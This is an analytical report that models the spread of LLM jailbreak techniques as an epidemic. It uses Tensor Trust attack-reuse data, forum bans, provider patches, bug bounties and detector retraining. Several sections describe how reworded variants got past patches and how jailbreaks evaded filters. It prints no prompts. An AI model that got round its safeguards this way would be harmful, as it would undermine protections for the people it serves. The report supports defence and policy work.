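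The table's illustrative figures come from the full equation and assume that users stay active for 10 days on average and that a library recruits one in 2,000 inactive users per day. The approximation is good when R0 is low, but it gives 2.5% instead of 2.2% at an R0 of 0.8 and breaks down at 1.

| R0 from sharing | Active users without the library | Active users with the library |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.5% |
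| 0.4 | None | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | None | 2.2% |
| 1.0 | None | 6.8% |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 34.0% |

With a prompt library, use rises smoothly through the point where the threshold would otherwise be, which makes the threshold hard to find in data. If 2.2% of users were active month after month, an observer who assumed they had all learned from one another would calculate an R0 of about 1.02 when the true value was 0.8.

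Closing the library would eliminate use of the technique only below the epidemic threshold. At an R0 of 0.8, use would halve about every 35 days and eventually disappear. At 1.5, it would fall only from 34.0% to 33.3%, because users would keep passing the technique to one another.

A constant ε is a simplification, because the number of visitors changes, old prompts sink down the page, and patches make them useless. The steady level also depends on users being able to return to a technique. If they stop for good, as in the SIR model, there will eventually be no one left to adopt it unless new members keep joining.

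A widely followed account can act as an outside source in the same way if its owner ignores the followers' posts. A hub within the community starts sharing a technique after a contact passes it on, and then amplifies the spread, whereas an owner who invents techniques or gets them from elsewhere will post whether or not the followers are sharing anything. These posts tend to come in bursts, so below the threshold each one would produce a jump in use followed by a decline.

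### Broadcasts and chains

A technique used by thousands of people may have reached them through a single post or a long chain of friends. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a measure to tell these apart. They draw the spread as a tree that connects each person to whoever passed them the item, then average the number of steps between every pair of people. In an illustrative group of 101 people, this average, called structural virality, is just under 2 if one account reaches the other 100 directly and 34 if the item passes from person to person in a single line.

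Goel and colleagues applied the measure to a billion events on Twitter, where people passed on news stories, videos, images and petitions. Popular items spread through broadcasts, from person to person, and through almost every mixture of the two, but structural virality was typically low, whatever the size of the event. Its correlation with size was between 0 and 0.2, according to *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool that reproduced part of their work.

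Broadcasts seem to matter even more on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that median structural virality rose only from 1.967 to 2.258 as cascades grew towards 3,000 people. Broadcasting dominated beyond that size. Scientific papers, which spread through citations, had a higher structural virality of 3.779.

A broadcast can make a technique popular even when R is well below the threshold of 1. Suppose, again for illustration, that an account with 100,000 followers posts a technique and 0.5% of its followers, or 500 people, start using it. If each user leads an average of 0.5 more people to adopt it, the total reaches about 1,000 users before the technique fades. With the same R, a technique that started with one ordinary user would almost never reach 1,000.

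Goel and colleagues also simulated spread on an artificial network. *T-RECS* reports that about one item in a thousand reached at least 100 people under one setting of the model. The items did not differ in quality, so the rare successes were due entirely to chance and to their position in the network.

Nobody has published comparable trees for jailbreaks on public forums. The Tensor Trust records come closest, but every player there received attacks one at a time and nobody could broadcast. Discord and Reddit probably produce shallower trees. If they do, the number of people who have used a technique mostly reflects the poster's audience and is weak evidence about R.

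### Removing the hubs

In the example community, hubs account for nearly all onward spread at the threshold. Suppose a platform removes all 50 of them. The 950 remaining users had 4 links each, but about 51% of those links led to hubs, so each user keeps fewer than two on average. Someone who receives the technique along a surviving link has 3 other links, of which about 1.46 survive. Setting T times 1.46 equal to 1 gives a threshold of about 68%, up from 2.4%.

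If any two users can share at most one link, the figure rises from about 3% to about 91%. More of the hubs' links then lead to ordinary users, so removing the hubs damages the remaining network even more.

The table gives the threshold after other changes to the same community, using the simpler formula. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change to the example community | Threshold for T |
|---|---|
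| None | 2.4% |
| Remove 50 users at random | 2.5% |
| Remove 25 of the 50 hubs | 4.6% |
| Remove 45 of the 50 hubs | 18% |
| Remove all 50 hubs | 68% |
| Keep every hub but cut half of its links | 8.6% |
| Keep every hub but cut 80% of its links | 32% |
| Keep every hub but cut 90% of its links | 54% |

Random removals achieve almost nothing because they mostly remove people with 4 links. Removing hubs works, but most of the benefit comes from the last removals. A technique with a T of 10% would still be above the threshold after a platform had removed half of the 50 hubs, and would fall below it only after about 40 had been removed.

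Halving every hub's links raises the threshold more than removing half the hubs does. A hub with half its links is half as likely to receive the technique and has half as many people to pass it to, so its contribution to R0 falls to about a quarter.

These calculations assume that users form no new links after hubs are removed. But a user who loses a favourite account can follow another, and banned hubs can open new accounts. The real effect of removing hubs depends on how many of their contacts find them again.

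### What happens after a ban

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users by then, which is about seventeen times its membership in the Shen study. The notice that replaced the forum cited Rule 8, which forbids anything that "interferes with normal use" of Reddit. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece, describes the same grounds. Neither article includes an explanation from Reddit of what the forum had interfered with.

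The same PiunikaWeb article reports that X, formerly Twitter, would prohibit jailbreaking in its terms of service from 15 January 2026, with account loss as the penalty. Pliny the Liberator, a prominent jailbreaker, had drawn attention to the change. Enforcing such a rule could remove individual hubs, whereas the Reddit ban removed a meeting place.

The hub calculation only roughly fits the closure of a forum, which cuts the links between ordinary members as well as those of the best-known posters. That should raise the threshold further, but all the posters remain free to regroup with whatever techniques they have saved. PiunikaWeb reports that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, but it gives no numbers. The ban may have broken up the network if most of the 229,000 never followed, but it may have changed little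 if the most active few thousand did and brought their readers with them.

Reddit's bans of other forums give a rough idea of how a ban affects activity on the platform itself. In 2020 Reddit banned nearly 7,000 forums in a campaign against hate speech. The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content* reported the company's own finding that 18% fewer users were posting hateful content afterwards. That is a modest fall for so many closures, and the figure doesn't count anyone who carried on at another site.

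The best measurements of displacement come from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked two waves of domain seizures by police in several countries, covering 49 domains in December 2022 and 13 in May 2023. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, and all of those in the second came back, after a median of two days.

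But their customers mostly did not follow them. The replacement domains drew 80–90% less traffic than the originals, even though they looked much the same. If hubs in the example community returned after a ban with 80–90% fewer links, the threshold would be between 32% and 54%, still far above the original 2.4%. By this estimate, a quick return under a new name would not necessarily undo a ban.

Although the replacement sites lost traffic, the attacks recovered. The first wave cut worldwide attack volume by 20–40%, the second had little apparent effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. The analogy with jailbreaks has limits. An attack service needs servers and payments, while anyone can copy the text of a jailbreak prompt, so jailbreak sharing is probably easier to restart.

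In an older case from the same trade, the large hacking site Hack Forums closed its main section for these services in October 2016 and banned their advertisements. The customers dispersed to Discord and Telegram channels that promoted individual services, and no central meeting place replaced the old one. A similar breakup among jailbreak users would replace one large audience with many smaller ones, which tends to raise the threshold for spread between groups. A technique could still exceed the threshold for spread within a single busy server.

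Breaking up a community in this way leaves the prompt libraries in place. If the example community lost all its hubs and a technique had a T of 5%, each later user would pass it to about 0.07 others. Hardly anyone would learn it from a contact, but everyone who visited the library could still find it. The effect of the ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak would be easier to judge if someone had counted visits to prompt libraries before and after it, along with membership of the Discord servers its users joined.

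## How often a user who receives a working technique passes it on

The calculations so far took the transmissibility T as given. T depends on both whether an active user shows the technique to a contact and whether the contact takes it up. Forum records show who posted a technique but rarely who tried it afterwards, so little is known about how often contacts take it up. The best measurements come from the study of Tensor Trust by Chen and colleagues.

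### A game that delivered attacks to their targets

In the game Tensor Trust, players attacked one another's bank accounts, each guarded by a model. An attacker typically chose from about ten accounts with similar balances, and took 5% or 10% of the chosen account's balance if the model answered the submitted text with exactly "access granted". Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply, the outcome and the money lost. The designers wanted players to use this history to repair their defences, and expected them to reuse the attacks too.

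Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

A simple count of reused texts would overstate the effect of receiving them, because a busy attacker might have picked up a popular text elsewhere. Chen and colleagues compared each text a player received with up to five that the player did not receive in the next two weeks. Other players had sent these texts within the previous 24 hours to targets with similar balances and the same model. The comparison covered 245,829 first receipts and about 1.22 million matched texts.

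### Players copied what had beaten them

| Text | Share that the player used against someone else within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and it beat the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and it made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and it nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| Received, and it failed | 0.72% |
| All received texts | 1.45% |
| Matched texts that the player did not receive | 0.03% |

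Players copied quickly, too. About 81% of the reuse that followed a successful attack within two weeks happened on the first day.

Cultural evolution researchers call this payoff-biased copying: copying what has paid off rather than what is common. Near-misses, in which the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, help show what counted as a payoff. They won the attacker nothing, although a research assistant judged that 98% of a sample of these replies appeared to grant access at least partly. Players reused near-misses about as rarely as plain failures. After adjustment for the text, the defence and the attacker, the difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.6 to 0.7).

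After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, almost always with a different text. The target then reused the successful text in 18% of cases and the near-miss text in 1.4%.

However, players who received a near-miss were about as likely to use a related text afterwards as players whose defence had been beaten. People may therefore see a near-miss as a sign that a technique is promising, even if they don't think its exact wording is worth copying.

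Programmers showed a similar preference in contests run by the software company MathWorks, where everyone could see all the entries and their scores. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests. Half of the entries were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time. In both settings, people could see exactly what had worked. Readers of a jailbreak forum rely on votes and comments, which may be out of date, so they probably copy less selectively.

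### Most copying came from active attackers

In 61% of cases, the player who received a text attacked nobody in the following week. Being beaten made no measurable difference to whether players attacked, but those who did attack were 31 percentage points more likely to use a text that had beaten them than one that had failed against them.

The difference between successful and failed texts also depended on how active the player had been. It was 0.4 percentage points for players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, and 17.4 points for those who had made at least 50 attacks.

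Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had received an attack before making their first, and only six of those 77 made that first attack with a text they had received. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether receiving a working jailbreak turns an ordinary user into a jailbreaker.

Whether a technique can spread depends heavily on how many of the people who see it take it up. In the example community, the threshold for T is 2.4%. If 10% of the people who see a technique take it up, active users would have to show it to about 24% of their contacts to reach that threshold. If 30% take it up, roughly the rate among players who went on to attack, showing it to 8% of contacts would be enough. If only 1.45% take it up, the technique would die out even if every active user showed it to every contact. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that take-up rates from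 the game apply to a forum.

### A rough reproduction number

Chen and colleagues found 3,896 cases in which a player received a text before first using it, counting each combination of player and text once. In 18% of these cases, the sender had also received the text before using it. This share gives a simple estimate of R.

Suppose that N players introduce texts that they did not receive from anyone in the game, and that each user of a text produces an average of R new users. The first generation of recipients who use the texts then has NR members, the second has NR², and so on. The share in the second generation or later is

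(NR² + NR³ + …)/(NR + NR² + NR³ + …) = R

R is therefore about 0.18 for exact copies. This is an illustrative estimate, since Chen and colleagues did not calculate a reproduction number.

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections that people catch from animals. In *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013) showed that R equals 1 minus the share of detected cases infected by the animal source. In 17 of 21 US clusters of one group of swine flu viruses, the first person detected had caught the virus from pigs, which puts R at about 0.2. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* applies the method to imported cases and estimates R at 0.79, close to the 0.83 estimated from outbreak sizes.

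The method works only if R is below 1, but it doesn't require researchers to find every case. It also avoids a bias toward large clusters. Cauchemez and colleagues give an example in which R is 0.7 and health workers detect 1% of cases, then trace everyone else in the same cluster. The clusters they find average 18.3 cases, while the true average is 3.3, because large clusters are more likely to be detected. An estimate of R based on well-known jailbreaks would be too high for the same reason.

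A second calculation gives a similar value for Tensor Trust. Players who used a received text attacked with it 6.8 times on average, and 16.4% of those attacks succeeded. Combining these numbers with the rates of reuse after success and failure gives an R between 0.15 and 0.23, depending on which rate is used for failures. This range may be slightly too high, because some attacks hit the same target more than once.

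With an R of 0.18, each introduction of a text leads to about 1.2 users in total, including the first. For R to reach 1 at the same reuse rates, each user would have to send the text to about 38 people instead of 6.8. A single post on a busy forum can reach that many people, although most of them may be less active than Tensor Trust's attackers.

### How far the estimate could be off

The estimate counts only exact copies, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. Players made 26,679 attacks with exact copies and another 32,175 with texts related to one they had received earlier. If related texts added new users in the same proportion, R would rise to about 0.4. That is probably too high for this game, because one player who tries many small changes would count many times.

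Rewording may be even more common elsewhere. In the MathWorks contests, Miu and colleagues found that small changes to the leading entry greatly outnumbered radically new solutions. Writing a jailbreak also doesn't seem to require unusual skill. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) sampled about 104,000 of 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary messages. But they identified attempts by toxic language, so they would have included rude messages that used no technique and missed politely worded jailbreaks.

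A single R also hides large differences between texts. The estimate gives more weight to texts that spread well, because they account for more of the recorded cases. For example, if one text in 190 had an R of 0.5 and all the others had an R of 0.01, the estimate would still be about 0.18. The longest chain in the game, through seven successive targets, suggests such a mixture. If every text had an R of 0.18, the expected number of cases that far down a chain would be 0.13. The texts that spread best may therefore have been much closer to the threshold than the average implies.

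Some transmission probably took place outside the game. About 14% of successful hijacks used a text that other players had used earlier but that the attacker had no record of receiving. If players shared these texts in chat rooms, the true R is higher than the estimate. R could also be overestimated, because a player who happened to receive a text in the game may have learned it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested whether players learned attacks by talking to their attackers. Players were no more likely to use their attacker's other texts than matched texts, so such contact is unlikely to explain much of the reuse.

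The game's rules make the comparison with jailbreaks harder still. Tensor Trust paid players to attack, and every attack automatically showed its text to the target. Someone who uses a jailbreak in a private conversation shows it to nobody and has to decide separately to share it. These differences would make R lower among jailbreak users. But jailbreak users can broadcast a technique, whereas a third of the players who reused a text in the game sent it back to the person they got it from. It is therefore unclear whether R would be higher or lower on a forum than in the game.

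### When people wait for a second source

The estimate of R also assumes that each exposure independently has the same chance, P, of producing a new user. The probability that a person takes up a technique after E exposures is then 1 − (1 − P)^E. If P is 10%, this probability is 19% after two exposures and 27% after three.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this simple contagion, because one source is enough even if it takes several attempts. In complex contagion, a person needs to see the behaviour from at least two different sources, so two posts by the same friend would not be enough. Centola and Macy suggest people may wait for several sources because an innovation lacks credibility or legitimacy, because it becomes more worthwhile as others join in, or because emotions build up in a group.

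Credibility seems the most relevant of these to jailbreaks, since many techniques posted on forums no longer work. But users can usually test a technique themselves within minutes, so they have less need for others to confirm that it works.

If everyone did need two sources, a technique could never spread from a single user in a large random network, because hardly anyone would have two active contacts at the start. A simple equation for a community in which everyone mixes freely shows the consequence. Let i be the active share of users and c the rate constant for take-up from two sources. Then

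di/dt = ci²(1 − i) − δi

When i is small, i² is much smaller, so users stop faster than new ones join, however large c is. The usual epidemic threshold disappears, and whether a technique spreads depends on how many people start out using it. In an illustrative calculation with c at 10 times δ, a technique dies out if fewer than about 11% of users are active at first, but grows to about 89% if more are. If c is less than 4 times δ, it dies out from any starting point. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting digital technology, likewise found that adoption took off only when the initial group was large enough.

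If users need more than one source, close-knit groups would also matter more than isolated links between distant communities. Centola and Macy consider people arranged in a ring, each linked to the four nearest. A single link across the ring speeds up a simple contagion, which needs only one source. But if people need two sources, it takes three links between the same two neighbourhoods to carry the behaviour across. A large broadcast could still help a technique spread by producing enough early users at once.

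This conclusion depends on people following the rule strictly. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), long links speed up the spread again when a few people randomly adopt with fewer than the usual number of sources. Tensor Trust offers some evidence that such people exist. The 10.0% rate is for a player's first receipt of a particular text, so some players needed no second copy. But many had already received related texts, which may have prepared them to use the new one.

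### When repeated exposure adds little

On the social news site Digg, seeing more friends vote for a story had almost no additional effect on whether a user voted for it. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, followed 3,553 news stories that reached the site's front page in June 2009. A user's vote for a story made it visible to that user's followers. After one friend had voted, 1.3% of users did the same. If ten friends' votes had each given users an independent 1.3% chance of voting, about 12% would have voted, but the actual share was roughly a tenth of that.

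This severely limited the spread of stories, because about 63% of the users who saw a story through friends had more than one friend voting for it. The average story was well above the estimated threshold for Digg's network, about 0.6%, yet most stories reached fewer than 0.1% of active users by spreading from the person who submitted them. Only the news of Michael Jackson's death reached a sizeable share of them, about 5%. Standard models predicted cascades about ten times larger than those on Digg.

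Ver Steeg and colleagues reproduced the small cascades with a model in which people decide whether to vote for a story only once, when they first see it. This hardly changes the threshold, since few people have seen a story twice when it begins to spread. Later, more of each voter's followers have already seen the story and chosen not to vote for it, so a cascade that began above the threshold can fall below it.

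The same rule applies to the example community. Suppose active users show a technique to all their contacts, and each contact decides only once whether to take it up, doing so with probability T. In a large random network, the threshold is then the same as when each link has an independent chance T of passing the technique on, but the final reach is multiplied by T. The figures below are illustrative.

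| T | Reach with a separate chance on each link | Reach if each user decides once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 47% | 9% |
| 30% | 67% | 20% |

At a T of 5%, the technique would still come to the attention of 13% of users, but nearly all of them would decline it. They would in effect be avoiders, even if they were just uninterested. Their refusal would greatly reduce the technique's reach without changing the threshold.

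Part of the slowdown on Digg had other causes. The chance that a new viewer would vote for a story began to fall after it had about 100 votes, perhaps because it was no longer new or because it had reached the front page and no longer needed support. Castaldo and colleagues also identify novelty as a major influence on online attention. A jailbreak may keep its appeal longer than a news story, since users can keep using it as long as it works.

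Other studies have found that repeated exposure does matter. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reviews research in which the chance of joining an online community rose with the number of friends who belonged, then levelled off. It also describes a country-wide randomised experiment in which exposure to several active peers produced more adoption than would be expected if each peer's influence were independent. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) associates complex contagion with behaviour that has substantial downsides or risks. Voting for a news story has almost none, which may explain some of the disagreement.

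### Cheating in online games

Cheating in a multiplayer game is a closer parallel, because players adopt a forbidden tool and risk losing their accounts. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analyzes 1,146,941 matches of the shooting game PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, played on a South Korean server in March 2019. The operator banned 6,161 of the nearly two million players (0.3%) for cheating.

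A study of cheating in a multiplayer game counted how often players began to cheat within a week of watching someone cheat or being killed by a cheater. It compared this count with counts from 1,000 shuffled versions of the matches, in which players' identities were swapped within each match, keeping teams together and shuffling cheaters separately from other players. If cheating were not contagious, the real matches should have contained about as many of these cases as the shuffled ones.

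Kim and Tsvetkova found clear evidence of contagion only among players who had both watched cheaters and been killed by them, at least twice each. Neither experience had a detectable effect by itself. Because opponents were mostly strangers, the researchers could not distinguish repeated exposure to one cheater from exposure to several, so the study does not establish complex contagion.

The operator published the date of each ban but not when the cheating began, so the start dates had to be estimated. For about 70% of cheaters, the estimate was two days before the ban. The method also gives no effect size, so it cannot be used to estimate β or T. Kim and Tsvetkova still judged the contagion weak, and they thought the rarity of cheating suggested that severe punishment was working.

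To start cheating, a player killed by a cheater still had to find and install the software. Jailbreak users can usually get everything they need from a forum post, much as Tensor Trust players who lost to an attack already had its text. But providers can ban jailbreak users' accounts, which gives cautious users a reason to wait until others have tried a technique safely. Repeated exposure may therefore matter more for jailbreak users than it did for Digg voters, but less than it did for the cheaters.

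## Patches, detection and account bans

Users stop using a jailbreak technique because they lose interest, the provider bans their accounts, or a patch stops the technique from working. The removal rate δ covers all three. Loss of interest and bans act on one user at a time, so their rates add. A patch stops everyone at once, so it needs a different calculation.

### What bans would have to achieve

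Suppose, for illustration, that users lose interest in a technique after 10 days on average (δ = 0.1 per day) and that T is 5%, about twice the threshold in the example community. To bring T down to the threshold, the provider would have to ban active users at a rate of about 0.12 per day. The average wait for a ban would then be between eight and nine days, and slightly more than half of active users would be banned before they lost interest.

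They also assume that a banned user stops sharing. A provider can close an account on its own service, but the user can still post on Reddit and Discord. Providers also see a user's conversations but not how many followers the user has elsewhere. A hub who tries a technique twice and posts it to thousands of people may look less suspicious than someone who uses it privately every day. Bans could therefore remove many active users without preventing most of the onward spread.

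OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which should make repeat users easier to find. No public figures seem to show what share of a technique's users any provider bans, or how soon.

### The race against a patch

A patch does nothing to slow a technique above the threshold until it arrives, so how far the technique spreads depends on how long the patch takes. If 5 users start sharing a technique and the number of active users doubles every 3 days, there are about 25 active users after 7 days, 127 after 14 and 640 after 21. The number who have ever used it is higher because some have already stopped. If the average user stays active for 10 days, that total is about 180 by day 14. These figures are illustrative.

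Slower spread helps the provider as much as a faster patch does. With a doubling time of 6 days, the technique reaches 25 users in 14 days instead of 7. Reducing sharing therefore limits a technique's reach even if the technique stays above the threshold, as long as a patch eventually comes.

The average delay can be misleading, however, because a few late patches can account for most of the use. If a patch were equally likely to arrive on any day, with an average wait of 7 days, half of all techniques would stop working before they had more than about 15 active users. But one in a hundred would still work after 32 days and would by then have about 8,600.

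### When user reports trigger the patch

Providers often learn of a technique from someone who has come across it, and more people come across it as it spreads. A simple model makes the patch hazard, the rate at which a patch arrives if it hasn't yet, proportional to the number of active users, A:

hazard = cA

Here c is the rate at which each active user triggers a report that leads to a patch. If c is 1 in 1,000 per day, the chance of a patch on a given day is about 0.5% with 5 active users and about 10% with 100.

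Let r be the early growth rate, βλ1 − δ. When there are A active users, gaining one more takes about 1/(rA) days. Multiplying that time by the hazard gives c/r, whatever the value of A, so each additional user adds the same small risk of a patch. The probability that a technique grows from 5 users to n before the patch is then

e^(−c(n − 5)/r)

On average, the technique gains r/c users before the patch. If its users double every 3 days, r is about 0.23 per day, so with c at 1 in 1,000 the average gain is about 231 users. A technique that grows twice as fast gains about twice as many users, while doubling the reporting rate halves the gain.

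In this model, reporting limits how far a technique spreads but does not change the threshold. A technique starts to spread if βλ1 exceeds δ, and c does not affect this condition because the hazard is close to zero when hardly anyone uses the technique. If the provider waits for several independent reports before acting, the hazard starts even closer to zero. If users stop reporting, c falls and the technique spreads further.

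### When providers find techniques themselves

A provider that searches for jailbreaks may find one before anybody reports it. The hazard then includes a part, h, that doesn't depend on the number of users. A technique that the provider has not yet found still grows at the rate r. But averaged over many techniques, including those that no longer work, the number of active users grows at the rate r − h. The condition for growth becomes

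βλ1 > δ + h

In this average sense, the provider's searching raises the threshold just as faster loss of interest would. But it stops growth altogether only if h exceeds r, which for a doubling time of 3 days means the provider must find and patch techniques within 4.3 days on average.

The table gives the chance that a technique starting with 5 users reaches a given number of active users before a patch. It assumes the same doubling time, a c of 1 in 1,000 per day, and searches that take 7 days on average to produce a patch.

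| What leads to the patch | Reaches 25 users | Reaches 100 users | Reaches 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports only | 92% | 66% | 1.3% |
| Provider's search only | 37% | 16% | 3.8% |
| Both | 34% | 10% | 0.05% |

Reports do little against small outbreaks. Searching stops most techniques early, but a few still become very large because the chance of finding a technique doesn't rise as it spreads.

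Some measures that providers take on their own initiative work more like reporting than like the search in this table. Anthropic keeps customer data from its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to research and mitigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A technique that more people use leaves more traces in such records, so the chance of finding it still grows with A. It may grow faster than it does with reports, since nobody has to decide to come forward.

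Automated testing can find jailbreaks without any users. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, and planned to continue automated testing after launch. This testing adds to h only if it finds the techniques that users are sharing, or close variants of them, and that may be uncommon. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says the latest models take between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak, depending on the provider. If experts can find new jailbreaks that quickly, there are probably a great many, and a search could find dozens without finding the one shared on a particular forum.

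### How long responses have taken

Several well-documented delays in 2026 involve Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems. In early May, its researchers found that a slightly altered viral prompt made ChatGPT produce graphic violent and sexual images, according to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*. They reported this to OpenAI the same month. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) says that OpenAI had apparently not responded by 22 June, at least three weeks later. InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a secondhand account in Ukrainian, says that OpenAI acted only after Mindgard had contacted the BBC.

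The same prompt also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. Mindgard reported the problem on 12 June and received an automated reply that day. About a month later the prompt still worked for the researchers, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), although Grok repeatedly refused it when Axios tried. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. A block that works only some of the time is a weak patch against persistent users. As an illustration, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

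In the race described above, the number of users doubles ten times in a month, enough to grow from 5 to about 5,100. Nobody has published how many people used the altered prompt, but the original was already viral, so many people had a text that needed only a small change.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak that made it identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users because it could not reliably check their nationality. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

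For 19 days, the withdrawal had the effect of an instant patch, but it also shut out every legitimate user. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the technique justified this. CNAS says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

An update also doesn't prove that a technique has stopped working. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards after the UK institute's finding about GPT-5.5, but that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

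These cases are a poor basis for estimating an average response time, because slow responses are more newsworthy than quick ones and few jailbreaks lead to export controls. Complaints on cybercrime forums that working methods last only a few days or a week suggest that providers deal with some circulating techniques much faster.

### Who can report, and to whom

The reporting rate c probably varies widely between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

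Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, may increase reporting by specialists more than by ordinary users. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), but researchers had to apply, and testing ran only from 28 April to 27 July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. The technique would then keep working on those models after one provider had patched it.

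Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and can also report it to other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the time between a report and a patch.

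Providers may also respond faster to techniques that have already spread. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic gives a technique the full discoverability score if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. CNAS likewise recommends that the US government consider how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. If severity determines how quickly a provider acts, the patch hazard rises faster than the number of users but stays low for a technique that only a few people know.

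Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Researchers could use these records to estimate the patch hazard. They would also need the number of people using each technique when it was reported to tell whether the hazard rises with use.

### Variants that escape a patch

Users may be able to get past a patch by rewording the technique, although the discussion so far has assumed that a patch ends the race. After OpenAI's November 2023 update, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested rarely worked, but modest rewording restored many. Mindgard likewise found that a minor variation of the ChatGPT image prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), OpenAI had also announced a fix for a different image technique, which Mindgard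 disclosed to the company on 28 January. Malwarebytes reports that changing the prompt got past that fix too.

Suppose a share s of active users have a working variant after the patch. The patch reduces the number of active users from A to sA, and growth resumes. If 127 people are using the technique and s is 10%, about 13 remain. If that number doubles every 3 days, it returns to 127 after 10 days. If half the users have a working variant, the patch gains the provider only 3 days. Recovery could be quicker, because people who stopped when the original failed may return as soon as a friend posts a variant.

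Repeated patches can still wear a technique down. If the provider patches the latest variants every D days, however few people are using them, the technique and its variants grow in the long run only if

βλ1 > δ + ln(1/s)/D

With an s of 10% and a patch every two weeks, the number of active users would still double about every 10 days on average, but with a patch every week it would shrink. These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the provider continuing to patch when use is low. If it patches only in response to reports, patches stop as use declines, and use of the surviving variants can grow again.

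The value of s depends on both the patch and the users. Mindgard suspected that OpenAI had added a simple filter without changing the model's underlying tendency to produce such images. A filter that recognises harmful requests in any wording should leave fewer working variants, but it may also block more legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Most reports of successful rewording come from professional testers, so s may be lower among ordinary users, although a single skilled user can post a variant for everyone else to copy.

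### Detectors that have to keep up

A provider can retrain a separate detector much more often than the language model itself. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of messages from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as the jailbreaks changed.

They then retrained a detector every week, treating its own classifications of new messages as correct. Over the test period, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with the detectors set to wrongly flag one harmless message in 1,000. Retraining with human labels worked no better. The method relies on new jailbreaks resembling older ones, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails when a completely new technique appears.

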